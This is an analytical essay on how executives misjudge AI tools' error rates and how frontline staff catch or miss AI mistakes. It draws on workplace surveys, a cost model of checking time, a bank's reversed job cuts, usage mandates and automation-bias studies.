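Executives were also more confident than workers about what leaders could see. In the survey, 61% of executives said leadership had full visibility into day-to-day AI use, compared with 36% of workers. Yet 72% of executives said staff used AI tools that the organization had not approved, so at least 33% must have said both. Leaders can know that unapproved use happens, but they are unlikely to see everything staff do in their personal accounts. Executives don't seem naive about concealment in general, though, since only about half of workers said that staff used unapproved tools.

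Surveys disagree on whether leaders overestimate how much their staff use AI. Multiverse's *New research reveals a critical C-suite blind spot on AI transformation* (2026) reports that 59% of leaders believed their employees worked with AI every day, while 42% of employees said they did. It also found that 23% of chief executives thought employees were handing whole tasks to AI, while 8% of employees said they were. Multiverse sells AI training. The survey covered 810 technology leaders and 1,190 employees in Britain and the United States, according to Jenkins-Smalley's *Identifying untapped AI potential in business leadership*.

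These figures don't prove that leaders are wrong, because one is a percentage of leaders and the other is a percentage of employees. Suppose there are ten companies of equal size, and 60% of staff use AI daily at six of them and 15% at the other four. Then 42% of all employees use AI daily, but the leaders of the first six companies, who make up 60% of leaders, could truthfully say that their employees work with it every day.

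McKinsey's *Leaders underestimate employees' AI use* suggests the opposite, saying that in late 2024 executives estimated that 4% of employees used generative AI for at least 30% of their daily work, while 13% of employees reported doing so. But McKinsey's chart divides executives' answers among several possible dates, so the 4% is probably the share of executives who chose "already", or about five of the 118 surveyed.

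Both surveys could still be right about whether leaders' estimates were too low or too high. Leaders would have underestimated use in 2024 if staff were hiding it, and overestimated it in 2026 if managers had adoption targets to meet. A company could have both problems at once, with staff exaggerating their use of the approved tool and hiding their use of ChatGPT.

### Whether workers understate AI's success

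Workers' scores might be lower because AI threatens their jobs. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, two in five employees believed that AI would replace jobs in their area. Employees who believe this have a reason to report that the technology works badly, and they may also sincerely give more weight to its failures than to its successes. If so, the executives' score of 75 in Asana's survey could be closer to the truth than the workers' 58.

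But a similar gap appears where no such threat exists. Gibson, Birkinshaw and colleagues (2019), in *The Hierarchical Erosion Effect*, surveyed more than 4,200 employees at four levels in 38 business units about eight ordinary company practices. Ratings became less favorable at each lower level, but the gap was smaller where executives shared strategic information widely. Gibson and colleagues think one cause is that people higher up identify more with the organization and so discount bad news about it. In Asana's survey, this would make the executives' scores too high even if no worker were afraid.

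Fear could still widen a gap that would exist anyway. It probably affects what workers tell their bosses differently from how they answer an anonymous survey. If staff exaggerate AI's benefits to their bosses, as Hale reported, an executive could hear that the tool is excellent while the same staff rate it poorly in a survey. Neither answer would be a reliable guide to the tool's error rate.

To find out how much fear distorts workers' ratings of the tool, a company could measure the tool's errors in a random sample of each team's files, then compare teams with similar error rates but different levels of worry about their jobs. If the more worried teams rated the tool much lower, executives would have some reason to discount their scores. If the ratings tracked the errors regardless of worry, as nurses' ratings tracked their patients' outcomes, executives should trust the ratings over the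 monthly summary.

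## How executives' estimates of AI reliability lead to misuse

An executive who overrates an AI system causes harm mostly through decisions about other people's work. Suppose an insurer's head of claims believes its summary tool gets 1 file in 100 wrong, when it actually gets 5 wrong. She might have staff use it on complicated files as well as simple ones, cut the number of handlers, allow two minutes to check each summary and set a weekly target for using the tool. She might also require a manager's approval before anyone rejects a summary. A handler who knows the true error rate still has only two minutes for each check. If a mistake gets through, the incident report would probably describe a handler who didn't check properly, although Parasuraman and Riley would call the executive's decisions abuse of automation.

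### What a wrong estimate costs

A simple model shows roughly how much a wrong estimate matters. Let p be the true share of outputs with an error, and q the executive's estimate of it. Checking costs c dollars a minute, and each missed error costs L dollars. Suppose a handler who checks an output for t minutes misses a share e^(−t/τ) of the errors, where τ is larger when errors take longer to find. If τ is 2 minutes, the handler misses 61% of errors after one minute, 37% after two and 8% after five.

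The executive expects each item to cost ct + qLe^(−t/τ), the cost of checking plus the cost of the errors she thinks will get through. The total is lowest when one more minute of checking costs as much as it saves, at t = τ ln(Lq/(cτ)).

The tool makes errors at the true rate p, whatever she believes, so the number of missed errors per item is pe^(−t/τ), which equals (cτ/L)(p/q). If her estimate q is a fifth of the true rate, five times as many errors get through as would with a correct estimate.

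The table applies this to 10,000 files when p is 5%, c is $1, L is $500 and τ is 2 minutes.

| Executive's estimate | Minutes per file | Missed errors | Cost of checking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% or less | 0 | 500 | $0 | $250,000 |
| 1% | 1.83 | 200 | $18,300 | $118,300 |
| 5% (correct) | 5.05 | 40 | $50,500 | $70,500 |
| 25% | 8.27 | 8 | $82,700 | $86,700 |

If the executive estimates the error rate at 1%, handlers miss 200 errors, 160 of which they would have caught with 5.05 minutes per file. If her estimate is below 0.4%, she thinks even the first minute of checking costs more than it saves, so she orders no checking.

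Overestimating errors costs less here than underestimating them. An estimate five times too high adds about $16,200 to the total cost, while one five times too low adds about $47,800. But an executive who overestimates errors might also drop the tool. If she believes the error rate is 25%, she expects each file to cost $10.27 even with the best amount of checking. If handlers can write a flawless summary themselves for $8, she will tell them to do that. With a correct estimate, the tool would have cost $7.05 per file, so the company loses about $9,500 over 10,000 files. She may never discover the mistake, because nobody is using the tool and there are no new results to check her estimate against.

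An executive who underestimates the error rate may not discover her mistake either. If she estimates 1%, she expects 100 errors in the 10,000 files and expects the handlers to catch 60 of them. The handlers actually catch 300. But if they and two levels of managers each pass on 60% of what they know, as in the earlier example of lost reports, she hears about roughly 65, close to the 60 she expected. The 200 missed errors cost $100,000, but that cost may appear months later as complaints and legal bills that nobody connects with the tool.

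Staffing cuts make the mistake harder to undo. Suppose a company has 10,000 files to check each month and each handler can spend 140 hours a month on checking. At 5.05 minutes per file, the work takes about 840 hours and requires six people, while at 1.83 minutes it takes about 305 hours and requires just over two. An executive who cuts the team to two or three and then learns the true error rate has to hire and train people before she can act on it.

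### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that all errors are equally harmful and equally easy to find, that handlers never reject a correct summary, and that they use all the time they have. It also assumes that enough checking would find every error. Real reviewers miss some however long they have, so extra time is worth less than the table suggests.

Few executives do this calculation, but any time limit implies an estimate of the error rate, even if nobody has thought of a number. If a company with the costs in the example allows three minutes per file, it is acting as if the error rate were 1.8%.

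An executive could set the same time limit without misjudging the error rate, because the formula depends only on the product of L and q. One who knows that the error rate is 5% but thinks a missed error costs $100 instead of $500 would also allow 1.83 minutes. An executive who knows both figures would allow the same time if the company paid only $100 of the $500 and the claimant bore the rest. Teaching that executive how often the tool fails would not change the limit. A short checking time is therefore weak evidence that the person who set it misunderstands the AI.

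An executive can also be right about the tool's average error rate and still set the wrong rule. Suppose again that there are equal numbers of simple and complicated files, and that the tool gets 1% of the simple ones and 9% of the complicated ones wrong. If handlers spend 5.05 minutes on every file, they miss 40 errors at a total cost of $70,500. If they spend 1.83 minutes on each simple file and 6.23 on each complicated one, they still miss 40 errors, but the total cost falls to about $60,300. Handlers who know which files are risky could make that saving themselves if they were free to move time between files.

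Handlers might also want to stop using the tool for a type of file it handles badly, which would require someone's approval. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, 2026) reports a survey of 116 company leaders by the consulting firm Pearl Meyer. Only 34% of top executives other than chief executives and directors said it was consistently clear which person or team made decisions about AI. At companies where this is unclear, handlers may struggle to find anyone with the authority to approve the change.

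The Pearl Meyer survey also gives some reason to doubt that executives base their expectations of AI on experience with it. About half the leaders were confident that AI would deliver significant gains within 18 months, and the share was similar at companies that had deployed AI widely and those that had not started. But with only 116 respondents spread over several stages of adoption, the survey could easily have missed a real difference. Leaders can also expect gains from AI without believing that it rarely makes mistakes.

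### The Commonwealth Bank job cuts

In June 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line. The bot asked callers what they needed and passed them to a specialist where appropriate, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bank said automating simple queries would free staff for complex ones. In July it announced 90 job cuts, and the Finance Sector Union's *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring* attributed 45 of them to the bot.

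The bank based its case on its claim that the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, as Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports. Staff told their union that calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, saying the bank would not be open about call volumes.

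The bank reversed the 45 cuts in August. It told Information Age, an Australian technology publication, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologized and let the staff stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payout. Finance Sector Union's *WIN* says management also admitted it had not properly considered that a rise in calls would continue for months. That is the union's paraphrase, and the union was a party to the dispute, but the bank acknowledged in its own statement that it still needed the 45 people.

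Both sides could have been right about the calls. Suppose customers used to make 50,000 calls a week, all handled by staff, and the bot then began settling 2,000 a week. If demand rose to 55,000, staff would be taking 53,000 calls, more than before the bot arrived. In that case, the bank would have misjudged demand rather than what the bot could do. Alternatively, the bot might have caused repeat calls by sending some callers to the wrong person, which would mean the bank had overrated it. The bank's statement is too vague to show which explanation is right.

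The figure of 2,000 calls also looks small for 45 jobs. If all 45 people worked 38 hours a week, the cuts would remove 1,710 hours of work a week, or 51 minutes for each call saved, and few simple queries take that long. Some of the jobs may have been part-time, and the bot may also have shortened the remaining calls by finding out what customers wanted, so the bank could have had better reasons for the cuts than the headline figure. But someone who had spent a week answering the phones would probably have questioned whether 2,000 fewer calls justified cutting 45 jobs.

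If the union's account is right, some managers knew that calls were rising because they were arranging the overtime. The people cutting the jobs either hadn't heard from these managers or had discounted what they heard. The correction came through a tribunal dispute, which a less unionized workforce might not have been able to bring.

Kathryn Sullivan, a former employee who had worked at the bank for 25 years, describes a similar surprise with a different system, a messaging chatbot whose scripts she helped write. In the Finance Sector Union's *CBA's AI debacle a case study in what not to do*, she says the staff building it never thought it could "complete the entire messaging process", and that she had expected it to take over menial tasks. She may have been right about the chatbot's limits, but she misjudged how management would use it. Operators who expect a tool to assist them have little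 reason to report that it can't replace them.

Other companies have reversed similar decisions. Information Age notes that Klarna, a Swedish payments company, rehired some customer service staff after replacing them with chatbots. Reversals make news, but companies have little reason to advertise cuts that worked, so we can't tell from these cases how often executives get this wrong. The argument has continued in Australia, where the heads of the four biggest banks faced two days of questions in parliament about AI and offshore job cuts in November 2026, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

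### Usage targets

Some companies tell their staff how much to use AI. The best evidence on the effects comes from a large Chinese medical-device company. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) draws on the text of every query that about 5,000 employees typed into the company's internal AI assistant. In the month after the launch in March 2025, only 14.8% tried it. The chief executive's office then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month, with a warning for the first failure and a fine of about 2% of monthly pay for repeated failures.

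About 31% of employees used the assistant for the first time in April, and another 9% in May. But 31% of queries under the mandate were exact repeats or had nothing to do with work. Of the employees who used the assistant, 95% submitted no more than 220 queries. Activity also surged toward the end of each month. An executive who saw only the totals would have thought the assistant was far more useful than it was.

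In July, after complaints that the target of 200 was too high, headquarters lowered it to 100 without having looked at what people were typing. Branches made the change at different times, and 15 didn't make it at all that year, so Gong and colleagues could compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target cut usage by 29 queries per person per month. About 90% of the drop was in repeated or off-task queries, and the number of useful queries barely changed.

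Sales per salesperson rose by 7%, and the time saved is unlikely to explain all of that. At two minutes per query, making 29 fewer queries saves about an hour a month, which is less than 1% of a full-time job. The end-of-month rush may have taken salespeople away from customers at a bad moment, or the branches that passed on the new target promptly may have been better run in other ways. Sales in the two groups had followed similar trends before the change, which counts somewhat against the second explanation.

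This is good evidence that a high target produces worthless use, but only indirect evidence about misuse, because Gong and colleagues didn't measure whether employees accepted wrong answers. A connection is plausible, since someone hurrying to reach 200 queries by Friday has less time to check the answers.

In 2026, some companies began evaluating employees on their AI use, while others pulled back. eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026) reports that Meta began grading employees on how well they use AI. The language-learning company Duolingo dropped AI use from its performance reviews about a year after announcing the policy, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon closed an internal leaderboard after employees cheated to climb it, sometimes to improve their performance reviews, according to the technology site 404 Media.

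The pressure to set these targets sometimes comes from the board rather than the executives who issue them. *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) quotes a company president whose board wants staff to use AI "everywhere every day" but who says there is nowhere the team can use it and be seen to succeed. An executive in that position may set the target despite understanding the system well.

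### More work than people can review

An output target can overwhelm the people who check the work. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The officer chose to measure productivity by merged pull requests, which are code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

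By the tenth month, output per engineer and the number of pull requests each reviewer handled had both nearly doubled, and the added pull requests were larger than earlier ones. Automated reviewers soon covered more of the code changes than humans did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. These shifts in review did not affect the company's measure of success.

The model above suggests that halving the handlers' checking time, from 5.05 to 2.53 minutes per file, would raise the number of errors they miss in 10,000 files from 40 to 141. But if the tool's error rate fell from 5% to 1.4% at the same time, they would still miss only 40. An executive might therefore be right to cut checking time as AI models improve, provided someone has measured the improvement.

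Something like that may have happened at the software company, because the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the share that needed fixes. This is evidence against the view that the target made the code worse. The models improved a lot over those months, and the automated reviewers may have caught what the humans no longer looked for. But some faults surface only after a year or two, and a flat rate on twice as many changes still means about twice as many reversals. The case also doesn't show that the technology chief overestimated AI, since someone who knew its error rate exactly could have decided the speed was worth the risk.

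In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of about 2,590 respondents, 78% said AI had made their reviews better and 4% said worse. But the survey did not support the idea that using AI to review removes the difficulty of having more to review. Interviews suggested that developers turn to AI reviewers because they have too much to review. The ratings of review quality are also self-reported, and developers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged their own speed.

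Software developers often complain about this burden. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), which examines developers' discussions of the subject, links unchecked, low-quality code to management pressure to use AI. It recommends that companies stop rewarding volume and count the time spent on review and rework. People who post complaints aren't a random sample of developers, but the same problem occurs in other office work.

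Niederhoffer and colleagues use the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks polished but leaves the recipient to sort it out. In their survey of 1,150 U.S. employees, 41% recalled a specific case that had affected their work, and 53% admitted sending colleagues unhelpful or low-quality AI-generated work. Respondents estimated that 15.4% of the work they received was workslop, and 18% of it moved up from staff to managers, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated "workslop" is costing companies millions and hurting team morale, study finds*.

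Niederhoffer and colleagues blame workslop on vague mandates and overwork. In the same survey, 41% of employees said leaders had encouraged them to use AI without detailed instructions, and most who sent workslop said they were overworked. People who felt competent with AI and in control of it were half as likely to produce workslop. The survey can't establish that mandates cause it, because overworked people might cut corners even without one. BetterUp, which employs two of the three authors, sells coaching to companies, so it has a commercial interest in blaming poor management.

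### Staff who bypass the tools

Operators sometimes avoid AI tools. WalkMe, which sells software that helps staff use other software, surveyed 1,700 senior leaders and 2,050 office workers in 14 countries, all at companies with at least 1,000 employees. Its *Enterprises Lose 51 Workdays Per Employee to Technology Friction Annually* (April 2026) reports that 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools and done a task by hand at least once in the past 30 days. A further 33% had not used AI at all.

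WalkMe describes this as "outright rejection". Lichtenberg (2026) adds the two groups together in *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI*, under the headline claim that 80% of workers refuse to adopt AI. The figures don't support that, because the 54% would include a claims handler who used the tool on 165 files last month and wrote two summaries by hand.

WalkMe's other figures also suggest that workers aren't rejecting AI itself. At least 45% of workers had used unapproved AI tools in the same 30 days. The 33% who had never used AI can't be in this group or among those who bypassed AI for some task, so at least 32% of all workers must be in both groups. Many of these people presumably like AI but dislike what their company bought. Among executives, 88% were confident that staff had adequate tools, while 21% of workers agreed.

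In the same survey, 61% of executives said they trusted AI with complex, business-critical decisions, compared with 9% of workers. An executive who trusts AI that much might see workers who bypass it as stubborn and respond by setting a usage target.

### When bypassing makes sense

Whether a handler should bypass the tool depends on the kind of file and how much time there is to check the tool's summary. Suppose a handler can write any summary by hand for $8, without errors. With well-chosen checking times, the tool costs $3.83 per simple file and $8.23 per complicated one, including the cost of missed errors. Writing the summary by hand would then waste $4.17 on a simple file and save only $0.23 on a complicated one.

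If the executive allows only 1.83 minutes for every file, more errors get through, and the tool's cost per complicated file rises to $19.83. A handler who writes the summaries for complicated files by hand saves the company almost $12 on each one. The usage dashboard would record this as poor adoption, although the handler is making up for a time limit based on the wrong error rate.

People make mistakes too, and counting them can change which option is cheaper. If 2% of handwritten summaries contain an error that nobody catches, each summary costs $18 once those errors are included. The tool with proper checking is then much cheaper, even for complicated files. With only 1.83 minutes of checking, writing by hand is still cheaper, but by less than $2. Dan Adika, WalkMe's chief executive, thinks people often ignore this comparison. In *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026),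 he says that if AI were wrong 1% of the time and people 10%, everyone would still focus on the AI's mistakes. He sells software that companies buy to increase use, but the bias he describes is plausible, since few companies measure how often their staff are wrong.

Some workers bypass AI because they have had bad experiences with it. In WalkMe's August 2026 survey of 2,037 U.S. workers, which Lichtenberg reports in the same article, half said they had spent longer trying to get AI to do a task than the task would have taken by hand. Only 24.6% said AI worked on the first try. Someone who has lost time that way has a sensible reason to do the same task by hand next time, though the reason weakens as the tools improve.

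Other workers have never used AI, so their disuse can't come from knowing how the company's tool fails. The third of workers in the April survey who had not used AI reported the least training and support, and Lichtenberg notes that WalkMe's full report describes them as not yet reached rather than resisting. At the medical-device company, a salesperson could use the assistant to prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60, yet few employees tried it until the company required it. The mandate got many of them to start using the assistant, but its excessive target then led them to type the same question twice.

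## When frontline staff catch AI errors and when they miss them

Companies often rely on the people closest to an AI system to catch its mistakes. Frontline staff sometimes do this very well, but being close to the system isn't enough. To notice that a summary leaves out an injury, a claims handler needs an independent way to check it, such as the original file. She also needs time to read the file and the authority to reject the summary. Finally, she needs feedback on past decisions, because she can't learn what to look for if she never hears which summaries were wrong.

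### Child-welfare screeners who overrode faulty scores

Staff with independent knowledge can correct a system even when nobody has warned them it is faulty. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, the screeners also saw a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculated from county records. The model predicted whether the authorities would later remove a child from home or receive another report about the child. If the score for removal was 18 or more, the system labeled an investigation "mandatory", and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

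A software fault made some of the scores wrong. Database queries returned zeros for parts of a family's history, so the model calculated the risk as though those events had never happened. The fault created a natural experiment that researchers could not ethically have arranged, since it would have meant deliberately showing screeners false scores about real children. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores from corrected data and checked whether screeners had followed the wrong ones.

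The screeners were good at recognizing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they ordered investigations for almost 60% of the calls whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The county then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

They did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the calls that the system had labeled mandatory by mistake, only somewhat less than the 66% they investigated among all calls labeled mandatory. Some of the mislabeled calls may still have warranted an investigation, since a family with a correct score of 17 could well need one.

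These screeners did use the score, which matters because a screener who ignored it completely would also appear to have corrected it. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the tool was introduced, but among calls whose correct score required a mandatory investigation, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The screeners had information that the score left out. They had heard the call, and they could look up the family's history in county records, which were still correct when the model's inputs were wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterward would do as well.

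The corrected score is only another estimate, and many of the errors were small, so the study can't establish how often the screeners were right. They also seem to have corrected individual cases without realizing the software was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners might have found the fault if the display had included the model's inputs. A manager who saw only the screeners' decisions would have had no reason to suspect it either.

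### Experts who followed wrong advice

Experts can have the evidence in front of them and still follow a wrong AI suggestion. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, found that radiologists at every level of experience were less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, though the most experienced were affected least. Moderately experienced radiologists were correct 81% of the time with right suggestions and 25% with wrong ones, which was almost as low as the beginners' score. Part of that drop may reflect how much the right suggestions helped, and it's unclear how the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

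In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British breast-screening program read 60 mammograms alone, then again with a commercial AI product at least six weeks later. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. The median reader caught 71% of those cancers (about ten) alone and 39% (five or six) with the AI.

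Eye-tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze slightly less often in these cases with the AI (0.44 times a second) than without it (0.47). The change is small for such a large drop in detection, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

The same readers correctly cleared 21% of the AI's false alarms when working alone and 39% when working with the AI. In another study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans. False AI markings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal with or without the markings.

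Expertise therefore seems to protect people better when the AI flags something wrongly than when it misses something. A false flag shows an expert where to look, so she can use her knowledge to reject it, but nothing on the screen prompts her to look for what the AI missed.

Wrong advice from a language model can mislead doctors even after they have taken a course on its weaknesses. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI diagnosed six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 14 percentage points lower, after adjustment, than those who received unaltered recommendations. If the whole loss came from those three cases, scores on them were about 28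 points lower on average. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

People may follow wrong advice from colleagues as readily as wrong advice from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Physicians can also ignore correct advice. In another trial covered by that review, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on difficult cases, while physicians scored 76% with its help and 74% without it.

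Most of these experiments include far more AI errors than doctors would meet in practice, so they don't show that AI assistance does more harm than good. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists lost accuracy by adopting its mistake in 12 of those 120. *Augmentation or erosion?* also reports a randomized trial of more than 100,000 Swedish women, in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard screening found 5.0. The AI probably caused readers to miss some cancers in that trial too, but they found more overall.

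### Knowing the task and knowing the tool

Someone can use AI often without knowing the work well enough to catch the AI's mistakes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to build six small Python functions with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect that the provided automatic checks missed. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts.

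Programming skill made a large difference, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Beginners fixed 17% of these silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Similarly, the West Point cadets were better than the public at recognizing aircraft, and they followed wrong advice less often.

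### Time to check

In the programming study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the defect. But they also spent a larger share of the time without typing on the tasks where they fixed it (62% compared with 43%), which fits with stopping to read and think.

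Participants could decide when a function was finished, so most who missed a defect stopped because they were satisfied. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A more generous limit would do little for people who already feel sure. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful than their confidence ratings. Among people who caught one defect and missed the other, the thoroughness ratings averaged almost a point higher for the one they caught.

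*Stuck on Suggestions* finds conflicting evidence on whether time pressure increases automation bias, and suggests that the effect depends on the task. This would make sense if people differ in how they use extra time. Three more minutes help a handler who opens the file, but do almost nothing for one who rereads the summary. A Patriot missile crew may have only seconds, which is too short for much checking, and a company can put a handler in nearly the same position by setting a time limit for checks that assumes the tool rarely fails.

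### Authority to override

The child-welfare screeners needed a supervisor's approval to reject mandatory labels, yet they rejected about a third of them. So an approval step doesn't necessarily stop people from acting on what they know, but much depends on whether supervisors listen. If the hotline's supervisors had trusted the score over the screeners, what the screeners knew about the families would have made no difference to these calls.

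People can also defer to an AI when they are free to reject its advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested residents, doctors still training as specialists, on breast images with an AI's estimate of the risk. In 19.4% of the cases where residents classified the image correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's care plan to follow the AI. They classified the image wrongly but chose the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations.

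Those residents chose the right classification but then acted on the wrong one, so a test of classification alone would have counted them as successes. Acting against the AI may feel riskier than disagreeing with it on paper, particularly for a trainee who expects to have to justify the decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the design of the interface.

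### Feedback on past decisions

Feedback may have helped the participants in the programming study. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and, after seeing how their code had performed, 51% in the next three. Their confidence barely changed. The study had no group without feedback, so some of the improvement could have come from practice.

Any effect of seeing the agent fail seems to have worn off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty. With so few cases, the result hints that warnings fade but can't show how fast. This could matter for a claims handler, who might work through dozens of correct summaries between errors.

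Everyday work can give frontline staff better feedback on an AI's false alarms than on the cases it misses. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis-warning model widely used in U.S. hospitals. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, 88% of its alerts were false and it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. A nurse who responded to enough alerts could have worked out the false-alert rate. She could not have worked out the share of cases missed because, even if she remembered patients who became ill without an alert, she would have had no count of them to compare with the alerts.

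Feedback also becomes outdated. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial warning that experienced radiologists used to an AI performing well might overlook a change caused by an update to the AI or the mammography machine.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People miss more errors when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people reading scans miss more disease as it becomes less common. In North American breast screening, only about 0.4% of women have cancer. Even if AI safely removed half of the exams from radiologists' workload, only about 0.8% of the remaining women would have cancer. When there is almost never anything to find, people tend to stop looking sooner and to demand stronger evidence before objecting.

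The same effect can reduce or even reverse the benefit of a better AI system. Suppose a tool gets 5% of files wrong and handlers catch 80% of the errors. In 10,000 files, 100 errors get through. An update then reduces the error rate to 2%, but handlers pay less attention and catch only 40% of the errors. Now 120 get through, 20 more than before the update.

A large enough improvement in the AI's accuracy outweighs any loss of attention, at least when all errors are equally harmful. That would not hold if the remaining errors were the most harmful ones. If the update had reduced the error rate to 1%, at most 100 errors could get through even if nobody checked anything.

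Adding reviewers doesn't always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) combined up to seven people's judgments of each image. This reduced misses in almost every condition, but in one experiment, when only 10% of images contained the target, misses increased with the number of judgments. This happened because a majority vote increases misses when most individuals are wrong. If each reviewer independently catches 40% of errors, a majority of seven catches only 29%. Sending a file back whenever at least one of the seven reviewers objects would catch 97%, but it would also send back every file that any reviewer flagged by mistake.

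Paying people for accuracy is also less effective when errors are rare. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a worker who checks an AI's output and is paid according to how often the final result is right. Suppose the worker needs $2 to make the effort of checking a file worthwhile, and checking catches 80% of errors. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, checking raises the chance that a file is correct by 4 percentage points, so the company has to pay $50 per correct file. At an error rate of 1%, it has to pay $250, and at 0.1%, $2,500. The company would pay this for almost every file, because almost all of them are correct even without checking. The calculation leaves out that workers also care about doing the job properly, but a company that relies on that alone gives them no financial reason to keep checking.

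### Bainbridge's argument and the loss of skill

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described much of this problem in factories and cockpits. A company automates a process because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to monitor the machine. The paper cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A handler could likewise tick a box marked "reviewed" without taking in the content.

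Reading summaries is more active than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply to office work. Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without practice applies more directly. She argues that people develop knowledge of a process only by using it and seeing the results. When the machine fails, the operator faces an unusual problem and needs more skill than before. Early automated plants worked well partly because their operators had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge doubted that later generations would have the same skills. Like those first operators, the child-welfare screeners had done the work themselves before the tool was introduced.

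She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. The managers presumably saw this as disuse of the automation, but it would have kept the operators in practice.

Recent evidence of skill loss among experts is suggestive but limited. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who performed colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. They found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after. The study didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the two groups may have differed. In a separate randomized trial, AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. Patients could therefore be better off even if their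 doctors had lost some skill, as long as the AI was on and working.

AI may keep newcomers from learning the skill in the first place. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who had just written code without AI could accurately recall a line of it, compared with 48% of those who had used ChatGPT. People who don't remember their code will find it harder to work out why it fails. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers say they more often lose track of what their code is supposed to do when they use AI, although they find and fix bugs about as often.

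AI's effect on people's skills seems to depend on how they use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment in which software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterward. In another experiment, people who had used an AI assistant later did better on a test without it, by 0.27 standard deviations. The benefit lasted among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts but disappeared among those who had asked it to write the text. However, people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway.

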